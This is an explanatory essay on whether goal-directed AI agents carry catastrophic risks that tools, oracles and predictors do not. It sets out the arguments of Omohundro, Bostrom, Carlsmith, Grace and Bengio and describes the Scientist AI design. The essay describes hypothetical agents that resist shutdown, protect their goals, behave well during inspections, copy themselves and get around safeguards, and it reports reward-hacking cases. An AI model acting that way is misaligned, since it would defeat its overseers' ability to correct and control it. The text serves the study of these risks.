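# Do goal-directed AI agents pose risks that other AI designs do not?

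## What makes an AI system goal-directed

A goal-directed AI system systematically chooses actions that make some states of the world more likely than others. Many arguments that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe are about such systems. Other designs predict events, answer questions or turn an input into an output (such as a scan into a suggested diagnosis) without choosing outputs for their effects. Researchers disagree about whether these designs would be any safer than goal-directed systems if they were equally capable. They disagree partly because they use "goal", "agent" and "autonomy" to mean different things.

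A hospital that wants to cut its waiting times could use a predictor, a system that estimates how probable events are. The predictor would use appointment records to estimate each patient's probability of not turning up, and managers would decide whether to overbook, send reminders or do nothing. The hospital could instead use a system that only answers questions, which the safety literature calls an oracle. A manager might ask which changes would shorten the queue, receive six options with an estimate for each, and pick two. The oracle does more of the analysis than the predictor, and its shortlist surely shapes the choice, but a person still selects the actions. Both systems are forms of tool AI, which supplies information or carries out a bounded function while people decide what to do.

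With an AI agent, the hospital's managers set the aim and leave the agent to choose the actions. The agent gets access to the booking system and the staff rosters, moves appointments, checks whether waits fall, and tries something else if they don't. If it moves a patient's scan to Thursday, no manager made that decision.

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), Grace (2022) says that a system without goals might do almost the same cognitive work as a goal-directed one, but someone has to figure out what would achieve the objective and then ask the system for that. A goal-directed system does this last bit of strategy itself.

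### A weak definition and a strong one

Calling an AI system an "agent" does not say much about whether it is goal-directed. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, surveyed the research and found no standard definition of the term, although computer scientists have used it since the 1970s. Companies that sell agents also define them differently. OpenAI defines them as systems that accomplish tasks independently for a user, while Anthropic defines them as systems in which a language model directs its own process and use of tools. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions. One of them, from a leading 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which includes a thermostat.

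Asking about goals is more helpful. The opening sentence uses the weak definition from *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, in which the research group AI Impacts tries to state the common argument in a strong form. Grace is the main author of this page too. A system that meets the definition may rank many outcomes and push toward the higher-ranked ones, rather than pursue a single outcome. It also doesn't have to be consistent. The page uses humans as its example of inconsistency, citing the Allais paradox.

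The economist Maurice Allais's paradox involves two choices. In the first, people can have $1 million for certain, or a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the certain million. In the second, they can have an 11% chance of $1 million or a 10% chance of $5 million, and many of the same people choose the chance of $5 million. If $u(x)$ is how much $x$ million dollars is worth to a person, with $u(0) = 0$, the first choice implies $u(1) > 0.89\,u(1) + 0.10\,u(5)$, which simplifies to $0.11\,u(1) > 0.10\,u(5)$. The second choice implies the reverse, so no set of values fits both choices. People who choose this way still tend to end up with more money, which is enough to meet the weak definition.

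The strong definition is utility maximisation: always taking the action with the highest expected value on one consistent scale. In symbols, a utility maximiser picks

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{s} P(s \mid a)\, U(s)$$

where $P(s \mid a)$ is the probability it gives to outcome $s$ if it takes action $a$, and $U(s)$ is the value of that outcome. Suppose the hospital's agent were a maximiser whose $U$ counted only the days of waiting it saved. One schedule saves five days per patient for certain. Another has a 60% chance of saving ten days and a 40% chance of saving none. The maximiser takes the second, because $0.6 \times 10 = 6$ and six is more than five. If the second schedule also exhausts the nurses, that changes nothing, unless exhausted nurses make the queue longer. $U$ has no term for nurses.

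A maximiser also takes every good opportunity to advance its goal, and Grace thinks people assume this about goal-directed systems without noticing. A system can tend to bring about an outcome in a range of circumstances without taking every effective chance to do so. Maximisers are consistent in this way by definition, but physical systems need not be. Grace worries that the argument for AI risk may use two definitions of goal-directedness at once, a strong one that requires this consistency and a weak one that doesn't. An interest in controlling everything useful follows fairly quickly from the strong definition, but the usual reasons to expect goal-directed AI, such as its commercial value, may support only the weak one.

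### From thermostat to maximiser

Grace sees something like a spectrum between the two definitions, with a thermostat at the low end. A thermostat makes a warm room more likely than a cold one, by one fixed means. It moves up the spectrum a little if it gets a better algorithm, and a little more if it can also control the windows. Much further up, a system keeps the same room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research, influencing the surrounding culture and building a mining empire.

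A horse is somewhere in the lower middle of the range of goal-directedness. AI Impacts gives horses as an example of creatures that are weakly agentic without being zealous. A horse looks for food and shies away from danger, but it does not take extreme measures to secure its food supply. Horses are also, plausibly, much more useful to people than they would be if they zealously optimised for something, which suggests that demand for useful AI need not lead to the most goal-directed designs. Humans are considerably more goal-directed than horses. They make plans that run for decades and invent new means when the old ones fail, though they contradict themselves as Allais's gamblers do. Grace considers them close enough to maximisers to be alarming. The ideal maximiser is at the top of the range, but working out the best action every time is computationally intractable, so every goal-directed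 thing that physically exists is at best what Grace calls a pseudo-agent.

Grace's most instructive example is a machine made only of a huge number of if-then rules, such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north". Someone could design the rules so that the machine reliably tidies a house, and inside that house it would satisfy the weak definition. But it would not find strange new ways to tidy, it might well fail in an unfamiliar building, and nothing in it would push it to become more consistent. In August 2022, Grace guessed that machine learning was producing something closer to this machine than to a maximiser. Her guess predates both ChatGPT and the agents of 2026. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tries to measure how goal-directed those agents are, but Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the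 Eye of the Beholder*, think nobody can measure this objectively.

The thermostat may not belong on the scale at all. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) requires an agent to act toward an objective, represent how its actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relation changes. A thermostat has the first capacity in a crude form and lacks the other two. If its wires were swapped so that the heating signal started the air conditioning, it would keep chilling a cold room indefinitely, whereas a person would soon notice the problem.

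The single scale from thermostat to maximiser combines several capacities that can vary independently. Grace herself suspects that a system's tendency to modify itself to become more coherent may be a fairly different axis from its consistency in judging options. In *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025), the computer scientist Chai and the philosopher Railton replace a single ranking with a space of seven dimensions, including goal-directedness, planning, learning and autonomy, and treat each agent as a point in it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use four dimensions, with levels from 0 to 5, and score some real systems on them. One of these dimensions is efficacy, which is how much a system can change its environment, weighted by how much that environment matters.

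| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays the board game Go) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 (chat only) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The car has the most autonomy of the four systems but is less general than an early chatbot. AlphaGo scores below ChatGPT-3.5 on goal complexity because that column measures how complicated a goal a system can handle. None of the four columns measures how strongly a system pursues its goal, so the scores don't reflect that AlphaGo plays every move to raise its chance of winning, while ChatGPT-3.5 mostly responds to requests.

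### Intelligence, affordances and goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides agency into three parts, each a matter of degree: intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness. Intelligence is knowledge plus the ability to learn and reason with it. Affordances are the range of things a system can do to the world. Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal. This is probably the most useful breakdown for debating which property makes AI dangerous.

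A system can have any one of these with little or none of the others. AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins, has a great deal of narrow intelligence, and Chai and Railton note that people do not typically count it as an agent, because all it does is predict. A chess program prefers winning to losing, and it can act only on the board. An old hospital script with the right to cancel any appointment in the database has worrying affordances, no knowledge and no preferences. Bengio and colleagues also mention people with locked-in syndrome, an almost total paralysis that leaves the mind intact. They treat the condition as one of zero affordances. (In practice many patients can move their eyes, and some have written books that way, which says something about how small an affordance can be and still matter.)

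Their examples of predictors with and without a preference take some arithmetic. Suppose 30% of patients with a certain kind of record miss their appointments. A common training penalty for a predictor is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to whatever then happened. If it reports $p$ as the chance of a no-show, its average penalty is

$$-0.3\log p - 0.7\log(1-p)$$

and this is smallest at $p = 0.3$. The training pushes the predictor toward the true frequency and nowhere else, so on their account it has no goal. Now let the developers double the penalty for no-shows. The first coefficient becomes 0.6, the minimum moves to $0.6/1.3$, and the predictor reports 46%. Bengio and colleagues say that a classifier weighted like this does have a preference. That seems debatable. The predictor now leans toward one label, but it does not pick its numbers for what the managers will do after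 reading them, and it is hard to see how it would meet even the weak definition.

The hospital example changed two of the three parts: unlike the oracle, the agent chose the actions itself and had access to the booking system. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) lists goal-directedness and directness of impact as separate characteristics. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel illustrate efficacy by contrasting a medical AI that suggests diagnoses with one that administers treatment through connected devices. An oracle that picked its answers to steer the managers would be goal-directed even if it had no access to any other system. Bengio and colleagues claim that an AI needs all three parts to threaten human control, so removing any one of them would deal with most of that risk. They apply this reasoning in Scientist AI, a proposed design that keeps the intelligence and drops the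 goals.

Autonomy, the ability to act without outside direction, is separate from goal-directedness. According to *How are AI agents used?* (2026), it depends on how people configure a system rather than on which tools the system has. A hospital agent that needs a manager's signature for every change has very little autonomy, yet it selects its proposals for their effect on the queue. A script that texts every patient at six each morning, unsupervised for years, is quite autonomous but has no goal. Miehling and colleagues also distinguish freedom to choose the means from freedom to choose the ends, and their definition of agency requires only the first. Chai and Railton observe that people still set most of the goals of AI systems, which then work out sub-goals and plans. A self-driving taxi, for example, is goal-directed even though the passenger chooses the destination.

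### How a language model becomes an agent

Most of the agents in this dispute are language models connected to tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers make them, starting with pre-training. Developers feed a huge amount of text to a neural network, a set of simple units joined by connections with adjustable strengths called weights. The network predicts how each passage continues, and after each error an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual continuation more probable. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge, because predicting text about the world requires knowing a fair amount about it. The model's predictions cannot change the text, which already exists. Bengio and colleagues therefore hold that a model which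 has only learned the distribution of human writing is not goal-directed.

Post-training comes next. It includes further practice on chosen examples and, more importantly here, reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The model produces an answer, a scoring process assigns it a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scores reflect which answers people prefer. With "verifiable rewards", a program checks the output, such as whether a sum is right or code passes its tests. Unlike in pre-training, the score depends on what the output achieved. If a model is rewarded only at the end of a long coding task, after it has read files, run tests and repaired what failed, training favours early steps that lead to success later. This is already close to choosing actions for their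 results. Bengio and colleagues say that language models typically become goal-directed through reinforcement learning from human feedback, together with training to follow instructions. They add that the goal a model learns may differ from the one its developers meant to reward.

The last component is the scaffold, ordinary code that turns a model into an agent by calling it repeatedly. The code sends the model a goal and a description of the available tools. The model returns text, which may contain a command, such as one to look up next week's free slots. The code runs the command, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, repeating this until the task is done or a limit is reached. Stored notes let the agent carry information across sessions too long for the model to read at once. *How are AI agents used?* gives the example of investing, where a language model without these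 additions can explain a strategy but an agent can place the trades.

Even a base model with no reinforcement learning can run inside such a loop. The scaffold writes the goal into the input, and Bengio and colleagues describe each output as a sample of what a human with that goal would presumably have written. So whether "the AI" has a goal can depend on whether the term refers to the model or to the whole system around it. A hospital that uses a model as an oracle could turn the same model into an agent by adding a few hundred lines of code and a password.

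### Loss of potential value

The arguments concern loss of potential value, meaning a permanent, large reduction in how good the long-run future can be. The comparison is between the futures open to humanity before an event and those still open after it. An agent that cancels the wrong operations could kill people, which would be a disaster but not a catastrophe of this kind.

Extinction closes off nearly all the better futures people might have built. A lasting loss of human control can close off almost as many while leaving people alive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. AI Impacts sets out an argument in which superhuman systems satisfy their own goals or at least "wrest control over the future from humans", and the result is a future that nobody wants. People might live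 on for thousands of years in such a future. If no election, invention or revolt could ever change its direction, the better futures would be as unreachable as if everyone had died, so the definition covers both extinction and a lasting loss of control. It excludes a collapse from which humanity recovers after two centuries, however many people the collapse kills.

The reduction in the future's value also has to be large, and losing control does not guarantee that. As Grace points out, people's values differ, so an AI whose values fell within the human range might produce a future no worse, in expectation, than one other people would have chosen. But someone who thinks self-government is a large part of what makes a future good would still consider losing it a great loss.

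## The case that goal-directed agents are the main source of catastrophic risk

People who hold this position think the danger comes from systems that pursue goals and are capable enough to pursue them against human opposition. They accept that predictors and oracles can also do harm. Patients could die if a hospital trusted a wrong prediction, and someone could use an accurate answer to build a weapon. But people can usually find and correct a tool's failures, whereas a capable agent with the wrong goal has a reason to prevent them from correcting it.

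### The chess robot

The computer scientist Omohundro argues in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that, without special precautions, a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources with no regard for people's safety. No programmer has to give it these aims. For example, the robot can't play chess while it is off, so if it can foresee and prevent a shutdown, it will play more chess by doing so. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro writes that his nine-year-old nephew can explain this to his friends, although adults at his lectures angrily disputed it.

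The robot also has a reason to protect its goal. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) gives the example of someone who tries to make it play checkers as well. The robot judges this change by its current goal and resists because it would play less chess. It also has a reason to gather resources, because space, time, matter and energy help with chess as they do with almost everything else.

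The same reasoning applies to the hospital's scheduling agent if its only goal is to save patients days of waiting. Suppose it expects to save another 1,000 days if it keeps running and none if the managers switch it off. An attempt to stop them has a 10% chance of working and takes effort that would otherwise have saved 20 days. The attempt saves $0.1 \times 1000 = 100$ days on average and loses 20, so a maximiser makes it. The agent places no value on survival itself. If the managers were about to replace it with a scheduler that would save 2,000 days, it would have a reason to help them switch it off.

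*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) generalised the argument with two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence (skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end) can go with more or less any final goal. A superintelligent system could therefore have calculating the digits of pi as its only final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate goals would help an agent achieve almost any final goal in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists staying in operation, keeping the same final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. He dislikes Omohundro's word "drives" because an agent can pursue these goals without feeling any urge, as most people do when they file tax returns to avoid trouble.

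Even a modest goal may not limit what an agent does. Bostrom imagines an agent that only has to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can keep checking the count. Another check might only raise the chance that it has succeeded from 99.9% to 99.99%, but a maximiser will still run it if it has no better use for the resources.

The philosophers Müller and Cannon reject the orthogonality thesis because they think a generally intelligent system would reflect on its goals and revise them. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini reply that many intelligent people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without reflecting on their goals in this way. They take the AI researcher Ben Goertzel more seriously when he argues that safety depends on the goals real systems end up with. Human intentions and training data will constrain those goals, so both of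 Bostrom's theses could be true of possible agents in general but matter little for the ones people build.

Bostrom also limits his argument to agents whose goals extend some way into the future. He notes that an agent might choose to change its goals, for example so that others would trust it to keep a bargain. An agent may also do better not to seek more resources if it faces rivals of similar power or has no easy way of getting them. He predicts unlimited expansion only for a superintelligence with no serious rivals. The argument therefore implies that many agents have some reason to gain power, but the strength of that reason depends on their opportunities and on how difficult or risky gaining power would be. Researchers have since tried to work out mathematically how general the argument is.

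### Goals, bad goals and success

AI Impacts turns this reasoning into a forecast. It assumes that people will develop superhuman AI, meaning systems at least as capable as any human at nearly all tasks and substantially better at some. It also assumes that nobody makes a special effort to reduce the risk, because the argument is meant to help people decide whether to make one. The forecast has three premises: some of these systems will have goals, the goals will be bad, and the systems will prevail.

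The argument requires only some AI systems to have goals. AI Impacts expects that some will, because buyers value goal-directed behaviour, training may produce it by accident, and a system with inconsistent preferences may have a reason to make them consistent. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, illustrates the last reason with someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and who could therefore drive in circles forever without ending up anywhere better. The argument also requires these systems to be strongly goal-directed, since systems only about as single-minded as a horse might never try to control very much.

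"Bad" here means that the outcome a system prefers would be about as bad as human extinction. AI Impacts thinks useful goals that avoid this are hard to find, because nobody has a full description of what even one human wants. Many bad goals are useful, and these are easy to find. For example, an AI with the sole objective of increasing a company's revenue might serve the company well for years, then gather power and disregard everything except laws whose penalties still outweighed the benefits of breaking them. Developers also have no reliable way to give a system the goal they choose. Bales and colleagues describe a system that was rewarded for its score in a boat-racing video game and learned to circle endlessly collecting points instead of trying to win. In another experiment, a system learned to pick up shields in a game with monsters, and kept collecting them after the researchers had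 removed the monsters.

Those mistakes were harmless. For such a mistake to be as bad as extinction, controlling the world would have to help achieve the resulting goal, which probably means the goal is long-term. Grace points out that someone who cares mostly about winning the timed chess game in front of them shouldn't spend that time gathering resources to improve their chess. The premise also concerns a whole population of systems. Even if one company gets the goals right, others can build systems with different goals, and the safer systems may not be the ones that spread.

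Goal-directed AI systems could prevail over humanity quickly, if one of them became far more capable than humans, or gradually, if many of them accumulated money and influence over decades. Bales and colleagues add that software is easy to copy, so moderately capable systems might gain power through their numbers, and that people might hand power over, as when an army lets AI control its drones. On either timescale, the systems' advantage in intelligence would have to outweigh everything humans start with, including money, property and AI tools of their own. AI Impacts says it doesn't know why it would. It calls the argument "suggestive but not watertight", and thinks each premise has a substantial probability.

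### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, put numbers on a longer version. He was working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and he tried to avoid relying on the idea of a utility maximiser. His argument is about what he calls APS systems, which have three properties:

- **Advanced capability.** They outperform the best humans at some tasks that give significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion.
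- **Agentic planning.** They make and carry out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- **Strategic awareness.** Those models are good enough to show what gaining or keeping power over people would achieve.

AlphaGo plans, but it has no strategic awareness because it models only the Go board. To be strategically aware, a system must be able to predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to prevent humans from turning it off, and it must use such predictions in its plans. The definition doesn't require a robot body or internet access, and Carlsmith says a system that can only answer questions may still count as an agent.

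Each probability below assumes that the premises above it are true, and the right-hand column multiplies them together.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
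| Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith published these figures in April 2021 and rounded the result to about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He calls the numbers unstable and subjective. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. Long chains of premises can also bias the result downward, because people hesitate to give any step a very high probability and each extra step lowers the product.

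Carlsmith's doubts about timing have little effect on his overall estimate. If APS systems were certain to be feasible by 2070 and his other estimates stayed the same, it would rise only to about 8%. The two premises at 40% matter more. Carlsmith thinks ordinary testing would catch many systems that seek power, and that penalising visible power-seeking in training might help a lot. And $1 trillion of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, would still fall far short of ending human control.

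The premise about incentives bears most directly on whether goals are the problem. Carlsmith gives a 20% chance that it is false, mainly because collections of specialised systems might do the work without together forming an APS system. He says he would be substantially reassured to learn that APS systems weren't uniquely useful. However, his total covers only catastrophes from power-seeking AI. He didn't estimate the risk from misuse or other kinds of failure, so his total can't show that agents are the larger danger.

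### A fault that resists repair

Carlsmith concentrates on agents because he thinks their failures differ in kind from those of other technology. He imagines an AI that runs the electricity grid for two towns. A flaw in its objectives makes it send power only to town A during certain storms. People in town B might die, but engineers can find and correct the flaw, and the future of humanity is not at stake.

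Now suppose the same system plans with strategic awareness and strongly favours supplying town A. It has a reason to behave normally during inspections, because an engineer who saw the flaw would remove it. More computing power would help it get electricity to town A, so it has a reason to break into other machines. It also has a reason to keep the engineers away from the controls. It would have these reasons even if it had no hostility toward town B.

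A misaligned agent could be cleverer than the people trying to contain it, and could plan ways around their efforts. The damage from a plane crash or nuclear meltdown is passive. Radioactive contamination spreads and is hard to remove, but it doesn't plan how to avoid being cleaned up. Carlsmith considers pathogens and computer viruses closer comparisons, because evolution or a programmer has optimised them to spread, but they lack intelligence too.

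A goal-directed agent could also search for ways around its designers' safeguards. Omohundro considers designers who deny a system access to its own code so that it can't modify itself. If modification would serve its goal, the system would treat the barrier as a problem to solve. If the designers give it an aversion to changing its own code, it might build a second system to run the changed version. Advanced agents are useful in large part because they can find solutions their designers never thought of, and that ability works equally well for getting around safeguards.

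A goal-directed agent could turn an ordinary mistake into a permanent loss of potential value by evading correction. With most technologies, people notice a failure, trace it and change the next version. Carlsmith expects them to respond to AI failures too, with recalls, new laws and perhaps international agreements, and he thinks this could well be enough. He points to high-profile nuclear accidents, which made countries such as the United States cut back on nuclear power. To cause a permanent loss, an agent would have to get past these corrections. It might behave well for as long as the risk of detection outweighed what it could gain. Meanwhile it might store copies of itself where nobody would look, earn money and become indispensable to the people who could shut it down. Each gain would make the next one easier and a later shutdown harder. If humans never regained control, a flaw that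 was once easy to fix would go on shaping the future. An equally large flaw in a tool does not set off this process.

The argument is weakest at the step from a wrong goal to an attempt to gain power, which Carlsmith presents as an empirical claim that could turn out false. An advanced grid system might plan cleverly for town A and never consider gaining power. It would have to overlook helpful options that it was able to recognise, and Carlsmith suspects this is delicate to train. But training would push in that direction, and the tests and incidents of 2026 give some evidence of how well this training works.

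### The argument from precaution

Bengio and colleagues argue that the precautionary principle applies because the harm would be extreme and its likelihood is very hard to establish. Under this principle, which is meant for such cases, people should evaluate a potentially catastrophic risk before taking it. Scientists have applied it to experiments that make pathogens more dangerous and to proposals for engineering the climate. Bengio and colleagues do not estimate the probability of a catastrophe themselves, but they cite surveys in which many machine-learning researchers put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from superintelligent AI above 10%.

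Bengio and colleagues see several ways in which control could fail. It seems impossible to define right and wrong conduct without listing every case, so any safety instruction will contain some ambiguity, and a powerful planner could turn a small ambiguity into a large harm. A system could also learn a goal that matches the intended one throughout testing but diverges from it later. It might seize control of the mechanism that delivers its reward, and then have a reason to protect both itself and that mechanism. And some people might release a self-preserving agent on purpose, for profit or because they want AI to replace humanity. Bengio and colleagues conclude that research should move toward systems without agency.

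This argument is useful because even someone who thinks Carlsmith's 5% estimate is far too high could accept it. It requires only that nobody has shown the scenarios that worry Bengio and colleagues to be impossible. But nobody has shown that a superhuman predictor would be safe either. The argument favours non-agentic systems only if losing control depends on agency, and if the benefits people would give up by avoiding agents aren't too large.

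### Corporations

Grace thinks the basic argument may prove too much, because most of it still works when she replaces "AI system" with "corporation". Corporations pursue goals because doing so is valuable. Nobody knows how to give one a perfect goal, and a corporation that cared only about revenue could do great harm once it had enough influence. Large corporations also do things far beyond any individual's ability, and they seek power. Yet most people think corporations cause serious problems that other organisations can more or less control, and don't expect them to end humanity.

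She considers some possible replies. Corporations consist of people, who can rein them in to some extent. Corporations also may not be intelligent enough to take over, or consistent enough in what they pursue. But if one of these reasons explains why corporations are safe, the argument about AI should include it as a premise and show that AI is different.

Carlsmith accepts that a corporation can outdo an individual, especially at work that many people can do in parallel, but human abilities still limit it and human values still guide it. Its accountants can report crimes to the police, and its directors have to breathe the air it pollutes. A company with no people in it would lack these limits. This seems a good reply to the objection that corporations also pursue goals, but it changes the claim. If goals were enough to cause a catastrophe, corporations would already be an existential threat,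 so the danger must come from goals combined with greater-than-human ability and little dependence on people. Carlsmith also expects pressure toward more complete automation as slower human workers hold their systems back, so corporations may become a less reassuring example over time.

### Small differences in values

Grace pictures acceptable values as a region, because people's values differ and even one person might reach different values after two equally careful periods of reflection. She asks whether training can get an AI inside that region. Outside it is a further region, probably a larger one, where incentives make a system behave acceptably despite its values, as they do with most bad people. She thinks this second region shrinks as a system becomes more capable. She also finds it hard to describe values that narrowly miss the acceptable region and would lead to disaster. For example,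 it isn't obvious that an AI that cared slightly too much about satisfaction compared with joy would ruin the future.

Bales and colleagues describe the usual worry that a supercapable system whose motives differed even slightly from ours might act like a genie that grants a wish literally, with disastrous results. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that human value is fragile in this way. A powerful AI that valued everything people value except relief from boredom might repeat one excellent moment forever. Grace answers that omitting a value entirely is a different error from getting it slightly wrong.

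Yudkowsky's example works only if training leaves out something a good future needs, and if the future's value behaves more like a product of the things it needs than an average. Suppose a good future needs ten things, each scored from 0 to 1. If its value is the product of the scores, an AI that scores 0.95 on all ten produces a future worth $0.95^{10}$, or about 60% of the best, while an AI that scores 1 on nine and 0 on the tenth produces a future worth nothing. If its value is the average, the two futures are worth 95% and 90% of the best.

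Grace thinks training would usually produce the milder kind of error. A child who draws a face from memory may forget the nose, but image generators trained on many photographs almost never do. This comparison is encouraging, but anyone can see what is wrong with a generated face. Carlsmith points out that the behaviour people reward stays close to the behaviour they want only while they can understand what the system is doing. In one experiment, human feedback trained a robot hand to appear to grasp an object without actually grasping it. Grace also accepts that training might produce a system that only pretends to share its developers' values and whose real goal could be almost anything.

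People can also tolerate a larger difference between a system's goals and their own if they can correct it. If the system accepts changes to its goals, a small error does harm only until someone notices and fixes it. If it resists, it keeps whatever values it has when people lose the ability to change them.

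## The case for capable AI without goals

Supporters of this position can accept most of the argument about goal-directed agents. They think humanity could avoid the danger while giving up little, because people mostly want knowledge, forecasts or designs from AI, and a system can supply these without choosing its outputs for their effects. A cancer researcher might want to know which compounds are worth testing, and a hospital manager which timetable would shorten the queue. Both can act on the answer themselves.

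### Tools, oracles and services

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an early version of this case in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012). His example was Google Maps, which shows drivers a good route that they are free to ignore. He thought a far more capable "tool AI" could work the same way. It would calculate which action does best on some measure, then show people that action, its likely results and the main alternatives. An agent could run the same calculation, but it would then carry out the action instead of leaving people to decide.

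Research on oracles started from the assumption that a superintelligence might have goals of its own. *Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) considered how people could use such a system by confining it and letting it only answer questions. People would choose the questions and decide what to do with the answers.

The engineer Eric Drexler questioned whether anyone needs to build a single superintelligence. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he described Comprehensive AI Services, a large collection of systems that each do a bounded task with limited time and resources. Some of these services would develop new services, so AI could speed up AI research without any one system having plans for the world. The hospital might use one service to forecast demand, another to draft rosters and another to check the drafts against the nurses' contracts. Managers would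 decide which services to combine and which roster to adopt. Drexler's model can include agents, but each would provide a particular service and have a limited job. A possibility like this was the main reason Carlsmith doubted the incentive to build agents.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes that people avoid building systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A self-driving taxi is autonomous and skilled, but it does only one job, which people chose. A chatbot that answers questions on any subject may be general and intelligent, but people still have to act on what it tells them. Aguirre thinks systems that lack one of the three properties can make workers more productive. He says companies want artificial general intelligence (AGI) because it could replace workers one for one.

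Aguirre's rule might permit some goal-directed systems, such as a hospital agent that has little autonomy because it needs a manager's signature for every change. Aguirre also doubts that advice leaves people in charge when the adviser is far more powerful than they are. They couldn't really understand its reasons, and it might have argued just as persuasively for a different decision. This is also a problem for tools and oracles, because leaving the decision to people protects them only if the system that informs them isn't steering their choice.

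### Scientist AI

Scientist AI is an attempt to solve that problem through training. It comes from LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025. Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, regards autonomous action by AI agents as the central threat, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio*.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) set out the design and a mathematical argument for its safety in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They worry about implicit agency, which is goal-directed behaviour that arises in training although the designers never specified it. They attribute it to two parts of the usual training. Learning to write plausible continuations of human text teaches a model to imitate human drives, including self-preservation. Reinforcement learning from human feedback then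 rewards the model for the effect its answers have on the people who judge them. Scientist AI's training omits both. Older oracle proposals tried to contain a superintelligence once it was built, whereas LawZero hopes to train a system that is very unlikely to develop preferences.

The design centres on a predictor that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. The predictor can estimate what a liar would do next, or what would happen if someone published one of its own forecasts. Bengio and colleagues call it "disinterested" because its training gives it no preference about which outcome follows. They expect such a system to be useful for forecasting, suggesting scientific hypotheses and checking what AI agents propose to do.

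### One query from start to finish

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether doing X, Y and Z would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin.

The first stage takes place when developers prepare the training data, before anyone asks the question. An ordinary language model would learn to continue a forum post about the recipe. For Scientist AI, software first turns the post into a record that a certain person made this claim on this site on this date. Bengio and colleagues call this step contextualisation. The software enters only direct measurements, program outputs and proven results as plain facts, and records everything else as something someone said. "Hello!" is neither true nor false, but it can be true that Bengio said it. Similarly, the data can accurately record that the Flat Earth Society claims the Earth constantly accelerates upward,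 even though the claim is absurd.

This means the predictor has to learn to explain why someone wrote the post, instead of producing more text like it. One possible explanation is that the recipe works. The design requires the system to consider whether a claim is true whenever it tries to explain why someone made it. Bengio and colleagues expect explanations based on facts to do well because a single fact can explain many observations. If a compound is poisonous, that fact explains a laboratory reading, a journal article and a warning label in another language. They treat this expectation as an assumption to test experimentally.

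In the second stage, training moves the predictor toward a Bayesian posterior, which is the probability that a statement deserves once someone has combined their starting assumptions with all the data. In symbols, the target is

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n)$$

where $y$ is the statement, $x$ is the context of the question and $D_n$ is the set of $n$ records. $P_0$ is the prior, the probabilities before any data, which might favour simpler explanations of the world.

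LawZero supposes that the predictor puts the recipe's chance of working at 55%. Some invented numbers show how it could arrive there. Suppose the recipe depends on whether step Y gives a pure product, and the prior probability of this is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The dataset contains some posts and a measurement that are six times as likely to occur if step Y works as they are if it doesn't. Multiplying the odds by six gives 6 to 4, or 60%. If the recipe has an 85% chance of working with a pure product and a 10% chance without one, the answer is

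$$0.6 \times 0.85 + 0.4 \times 0.10 = 0.55$$

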